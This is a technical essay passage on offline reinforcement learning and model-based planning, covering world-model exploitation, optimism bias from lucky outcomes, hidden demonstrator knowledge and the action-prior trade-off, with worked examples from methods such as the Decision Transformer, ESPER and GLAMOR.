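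Training could also introduce exploitation. WATO adjusts the generator 10,000 times to lower a cost predicted by one frozen world model, so training is itself a long search against that model. If the search reaches an error in the model, the generator can learn to produce plans that depend on that error. Kim and Sreenath warn that this can happen, and that neither the imitation loss nor the distance terms guarantee accurate predictions.

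The results so far suggest that this did not outweigh the benefits. A single sample from the trained generator succeeded more often than the best of eight samples from the imitation-only model. Running the same optimiser again at deployment raised WATO's average success by 1.3 points and did not lower success on any of the seven tasks. If the optimiser were mainly finding errors in LeWM, the extra run should have made some plans worse.

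But Kim and Sreenath don't compare the predicted cost of the executed plans with their real cost, so the gap between them is unknown. A direct test would be to save the generator at intervals during a longer training run and execute single samples from each version. If the predicted cost kept falling while the real cost rose, the generator would have learned to exploit the model, and drawing fewer samples at deployment would not help.

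## What goes wrong when actions are inferred from good outcomes?

A planner can choose badly even if all its candidate actions are common in the data and its joint model has learned the data distribution exactly. The model generates outcomes as well as actions, so a sample may rank first because of a lucky outcome that the action can't reproduce. The recorded actions may also have worked only because the people who chose them knew something that the model's inputs leave out.

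### Choosing the lucky sample

Suppose a safe action always returns 5, while a risky action returns 10 or −10 with equal probability, and each action makes up half of the recorded data. A perfectly trained joint model then generates the safe action in half of its samples, the risky action with a return of 10 in a quarter, and the risky action with a return of −10 in the other quarter. The planner executes the action from the sample with the highest return, which with enough samples will almost always be the risky one. But the planner controls only the action, not the outcome, so it gets 0 on average instead of the 5 it would get from the safe action.

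| Samples | Average predicted return | Average real return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

A larger search makes the choice worse here, even though the model has no errors, because the planner scores each action by a single sampled outcome. With a perfect model, more search is harmless only if the planner scores each action by its average outcome.

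Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) gave nearly the same example in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, with a safe action whose reward is 6 or 4. They argue that beam search in the Trajectory Transformer is prone to this optimism bias. Taking the most likely next state, as the released planner does, reduces the risk but ignores unlikely disasters. With this method, an action with a reward of 6 nine times in ten and −100 otherwise would look better than the safe action, though its average reward is −4.6.

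PETS scores each action sequence by averaging 20 simulated outcomes, so the risky action has only a 0.6% chance of outscoring the safe one. But if a search scored 256 risky plans independently, at least one would outscore the safe action 78% of the time. A large search therefore needs to simulate more outcomes per plan or use the same random draws for every plan.

A model that generates actions for a requested return, such as the Decision Transformer, has the same problem even though it does no search. If the user requests a return of 10, it always chooses the risky action, because no safe action in the data returned 10. Requesting 5 would give the right answer, but the user would have to know that 5 is the best achievable average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a target set too low can lead the model to imitate mediocre behaviour.

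### Optimism on the road

Villaflor and colleagues tested this in a simple driving simulation. A car follows another for ten seconds and earns reward for distance, with a penalty of 100 for a crash. Half the time the leading car brakes hard at the last moment, and otherwise it speeds up. The following car can't tell which it will do. The data come from controllers that varied in aggressiveness, some of which crashed.

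| Method | Average return | Runs without a crash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 58.0 | 100 |
| Decision Transformer, highest recorded return requested | 28.5 | 50 |
| Decision Transformer, request tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100 |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100 |
| Trajectory Transformer, less filtering of unlikely samples | 67.3 | 92 |
| Villaflor and colleagues' planner | 78.5 | 100 |

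When conditioned on the highest recorded return, the Decision Transformer crashed every time the leading car braked. The Trajectory Transformer's default search did little better than imitation. Loosening the filter that keeps this search near the data raised the average return but caused crashes. The filter therefore also limited how much the planner could improve on the data.

Their own planner uses one model for the driver's behaviour and another for how the world responds. Each has a short discrete code that stays fixed for the whole plan, with at most 16 values, so the planner can predict the return $\hat R_{ij}$ for every combination of behaviour $i$ and future $j$. It then chooses

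$$\max_i\,\min_j\,\hat R_{ij},$$

the behaviour with the best worst case. In the example with two actions, this gives the safe one. But the rule can be too cautious. It would reject an action that pays 100 in 99% of cases and 4 otherwise in favour of a certain 5.

The results in CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator, are less clear. In an unfamiliar town, the Trajectory Transformer completed 89% of routes, imitation 95% and the new planner 96%. Villaflor and colleagues suspect that optimism caused the Trajectory Transformer's failures but don't isolate its effect. IQL, which uses neither a world model nor a worst-case search, completed 99%. On a second CARLA benchmark, requesting the highest recorded return led to fewer collisions per kilometre than imitation did, the opposite of what we would expect from optimism alone.

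### Removing chance from the target

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed that more data can't solve the problem. In their gambling task, one action always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 half the time and −6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. If the data contain both actions equally often, a third of the trajectories with a return of 1 come from the gamble. A model that imitates those trajectories will gamble a third of the time, however many it is trained on.

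They also proved when such a model can reliably achieve a requested outcome. Given the actions so far, knowing the outcome must not change the probabilities of the next states. Winning at gambling doesn't meet this condition, because knowing that the gambler won changes the probabilities of each spin's results. The condition is met if the requested outcome is instead a strategy's average return.

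Their method, ESPER, replaces each recorded return with such an average:

1. A network assigns trajectories to clusters. It learns to make the cluster informative about the actions but useless to a second network that predicts the next state.
2. Another network estimates the average return of each cluster.
3. A policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, given the state and this average.

On the gambling task, ESPER earned the maximum of 1.0, compared with −0.02 for the Decision Transformer. On a version of the puzzle 2048, ESPER won 81% of games and the Decision Transformer won 57%. Training on all five million frames of 2048 data instead of 5% of them did not help the Decision Transformer. ESPER also won almost every game of Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes fails to block. The size of its lead over the Decision Transformer in Connect Four is uncertain, because the paper's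 table gives the Decision Transformer an average of 0.8, while the text gives at most 0.2.

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, criticise ESPER for ignoring random rewards and for blending different behaviours that have the same average return. They also object that the codes in Villaflor and colleagues' planner can still contain information about chance events. In their own method, a code $z$ summarises the future of each trajectory, subject to

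$$I(r_t;z\mid h_t,s_t,a_t)=0,\qquad I(s_{t+1};z\mid h_t,s_t,a_t)=0,$$

where $h_t$ is the history before step $t$ and $I$ is mutual information, which is zero when one quantity reveals nothing about the other. The code may record which actions the agent took, but nothing about how chance turned out.

In an example from Yang and colleagues, one action gives a reward of 100 with a probability of 1% and nothing otherwise, while another always gives 10. A model asked for a reward of 100 chooses the first action, even though its average reward is only 1. Their method instead uses codes that are constrained so that a code can represent choosing the first action but not receiving the 100. A value network learns the average return for each code, and the controller samples many codes and uses the one with the highest value. Yang and colleagues prove that this value equals the real average return if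 training is exact and the data follow the same dynamics as the real system.

On FrozenLake, a grid where the agent sometimes slips sideways, the method did about as well as the Decision Transformer when the data was fairly good. When 70% of the data-collecting policy's choices were replaced with random actions, the Decision Transformer was hardly better than imitation, while the method still performed reasonably well.

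Researchers still report over-optimistic plans from joint models. *Cost-Aware Diffusion Active Search* (Banerjee and Schneider, 2026) studies planning for robots that look for objects with noisy sensors. When a diffusion model generated the robot's future beliefs together with its actions, the plans assumed favourable observations and explored too little. Banerjee and Schneider instead generate only the actions, given the current belief, and guide them with a reward averaged over possible object locations and sensor readings. They report that this planner found all the objects more often than standard offline methods. This is evidence against sampling outcomes jointly with actions in such tasks, but not against learning a distribution over actions, which their planner still uses.

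Requesting a return also remains common. *Bayesian Flow Networks for Offline Trajectory Planning* (2026) does so because it is easier than training a separate return model and performed better in earlier work. *DPDP* (2026) describes the practice as drawing trajectories that resemble those that reached the requested return. In a random environment, the drawn trajectories also reproduce the lucky outcomes in those they resemble. Standard benchmarks seldom reveal this problem because, as Paster and colleagues point out, they are almost deterministic.

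Averaging over outcomes works only if the model predicts failures often enough. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), a robot failed to lift a milk carton, but the world model generated a successful lift. The paper attributes this to training data that contain mostly successes. A planner that averaged many such predictions would still be too optimistic.

### When the demonstrator knew more

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes an error that averaging can't remove even if the model fits its data perfectly. In its example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

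Each of the two boxes is chosen in half the recordings, and the prize follows every time. A sequence model trained on these recordings therefore predicts a prize with certainty whichever box the planner selects, although the real chance is one half. Both actions are common in the training data, and a thousand outcomes sampled from the model for either one would all be prizes.

The error comes from conditioning on the action when the planner needs to intervene. Conditioning means looking only at the recorded cases in which the action occurred. In those cases, opening box 1 is evidence that the prize is in box 1. Intervening, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, means setting the action without knowledge of the hidden fact $\theta$, here the location of the prize. The choice then reveals nothing about $\theta$, so the calculation uses the original probabilities:

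$$P(o\mid a)=\sum_\theta P(o\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta\mid a)=1,\qquad
P(o\mid\mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_\theta P(o\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta)=\tfrac12,$$

where $o$ stands for finding the prize.

The same thing could happen with driving data. Suppose drivers overtake on a certain bend only when a roadside mirror shows a clear road, which is 70% of the time, and the recordings leave out the mirror. The model learns that overtaking there never causes a collision. A planner that overtook there without seeing the mirror would meet an oncoming car 30% of the time.

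An ordinary dynamics model trained on these recordings would make the same mistake, so joint modelling doesn't cause it. But a sequence model with a long memory can make it repeatedly, because its own past actions become part of its input. Ortega and colleagues show this with five slot machines. The best one pays 75% of the time and each of the others pays 25% of the time. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model imitates the expert without being told which machine is best.

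Suppose the model picks machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats that pick as the expert's, the pick multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, by six, and the loss divides them by three. The probability that machine 3 is best therefore rises from 20% to 33%. If the model treats the pick as an intervention, only the loss is evidence, and the probability falls to 8%.

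Ortega and colleagues show three 20-round runs with conditioning and three with intervention. With conditioning, the model settled on the best machine in one run and mostly chose a bad one in the other two. In one of those two, it chose the same bad machine in 19 rounds and won five times. With intervention, it was mostly choosing the best machine by the end of all three runs. Six runs are only an illustration, but the calculation explains the pattern.

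Their training remedy, which they call counterfactual teaching, works as follows:

1. Draw a task and tell the expert, but not the model, the hidden fact.
2. Let the model predict the expert's next action, sample an action from that prediction and execute it.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done, and train the model to give that action a higher probability.
4. Add the model's own action and the real observation to the history. Train the model to predict the observation as usual, and repeat.

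The model's own actions then appear in the history with no link to the hidden fact, so the model learns not to treat them as evidence about that fact. Without this scheme, the model would learn from histories in which the expert chose every action.

The remedy requires an expert who can answer during training. Recordings can't replace the expert, because if the model chooses a different action from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Another recording that begins with the model's action may come from a task with a different hidden fact. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open problem. They add that the error is small when the observations reveal the hidden fact, as they would if the camera captured the mirror.

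### The trade-off in Bayes' rule

Inferring actions from a goal also mixes up how well an action works with how often people chose it. For an action $a$, a state $s$ and a goal $g$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(a\mid s,g)=\log p(g\mid s,a)+\log p(a\mid s)-\log p(g\mid s).$$

The first term on the right measures how likely the action is to lead to the goal. The second is the action prior, which favours familiar actions. The third is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

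The action prior, meaning how often each action appears in the data, can keep a model from reliably choosing a much better action. In a test by Yang and colleagues, one option pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%, but the better option makes up only 10% of the recorded choices. Each option therefore accounts for half of the recorded payouts. A model that infers the action from a payout chooses each option half the time and succeeds 50% of the time, while always choosing the better option would succeed 90% of the time.

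Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2020), in *Planning from Pixels Using Inverse Dynamics Models*, remove the prior by dividing by it. Their planner, GLAMOR, learns one network for the actions that led from a start to a goal and another for the actions that followed the start, whatever the goal. It searches for the sequence $a_{1:k-1}$ that maximises

$$\gamma^k\,\frac{p(a_{1:k-1}\mid s_1,\,s_k=g)}{p(a_{1:k-1}\mid s_1)},$$

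where $\gamma<1$ favours shorter plans. By Bayes' rule, the fraction is proportional to the probability that the sequence reaches the goal. In the test with two options, it ranks the better one nine times as high as the other.

GLAMOR matched or beat two earlier methods on 17 of 21 Atari and simulated control tasks with image goals. One of these methods imitates the actions that led to each goal without dividing by the prior. After 500,000 steps of experience, GLAMOR reached 97% of the goals on the cart-and-pole task, while that method reached 9%. GLAMOR also plans whole sequences of actions, so the gain doesn't come from the division alone.

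Dividing by the prior removes the term that kept the search near the data. Suppose a familiar action has a prior of 0.2 and a probability of 0.5 given the goal, so its ratio is 2.5. For an action that almost never occurs, the networks might output a prior of 0.00001 and a probability of 0.0001 given the goal. Training hardly corrects errors this small, but the ratio is 10, so the planner would choose the unfamiliar action. The true ratio can't exceed $1/p(g\mid s)$, which is 5 if a fifth of the recordings reach the goal, but the unfamiliar action would still rank first if the estimate were capped at 5.

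A planner can avoid much of this conflict by using the prior only to exclude actions. For example, it could discard every action with a prior below 5% and rank the rest by how likely they are to lead to the goal. In the test with two options, it would keep both and choose the better one. The Trajectory Transformer's filter does something close to this. The method fails only when the right action's prior is below the limit.

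Dividing by the prior doesn't correct for luck or hidden knowledge. If the goal is a return of 10, the risky action still scores higher, because the safe one never reaches that return. In the recordings of the two boxes, both boxes have the same ratio, and the model still predicts a prize from either.

### When the data lack the right action

A planner that stays near its data is limited by the quality of those data. If each of ten necessary actions has a 1% probability under the prior, the model generates the whole sequence on average once in $10^{20}$ samples. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises a 2022 proof by Brandfonbrener and colleagues that imitating trajectories that achieved a requested return finds the best policy only under strong conditions, including nearly deterministic dynamics and data that cover expert behaviour.

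Collecting more data can remove this limit. GLAMOR executes its own plans but replaces each action with a random one with probability $\epsilon$, which falls to 0.1 during training. It stores the results and retrains both networks, treating every state it reached as a goal. New actions that work become more common in the data, and the networks learn the actual results of those that fail. Random replacement also gives every action a minimum frequency, which keeps the ratio from depending on near-zero probabilities.

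GLAMOR often performed well even when all its training data came from random actions. With uniformly random data, the prior is the same for every action, so dividing by it doesn't change how the actions rank. Training on random actions works best when the set of actions is small. With ten possible actions and $\epsilon=0.1$, a particular new action is chosen by random replacement at a given step about once in 100 episodes, but three particular new actions in a row are chosen only about once in a million. Learning long, coordinated movements therefore requires a better way to explore, or new demonstrations.

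Random actions also help with the problem of hidden knowledge, because they don't depend on what a demonstrator knew. GLAMOR partly avoids this problem even without random actions, because it fixes its whole plan at the start of an episode, so its later actions can't respond to anything that happens after that.

Mixing new data with the old recordings only partly corrects the model. Suppose a simulator adds as many blind overtaking attempts on the bend as there are recorded ones. The blind attempts end in a collision 30% of the time and the recorded ones never do, so the model learns a risk of 15%. Estimating the risk from the blind attempts alone would give the correct figure of 30%, but someone has to label those attempts as blind, and no one could collect them safely on a real road.
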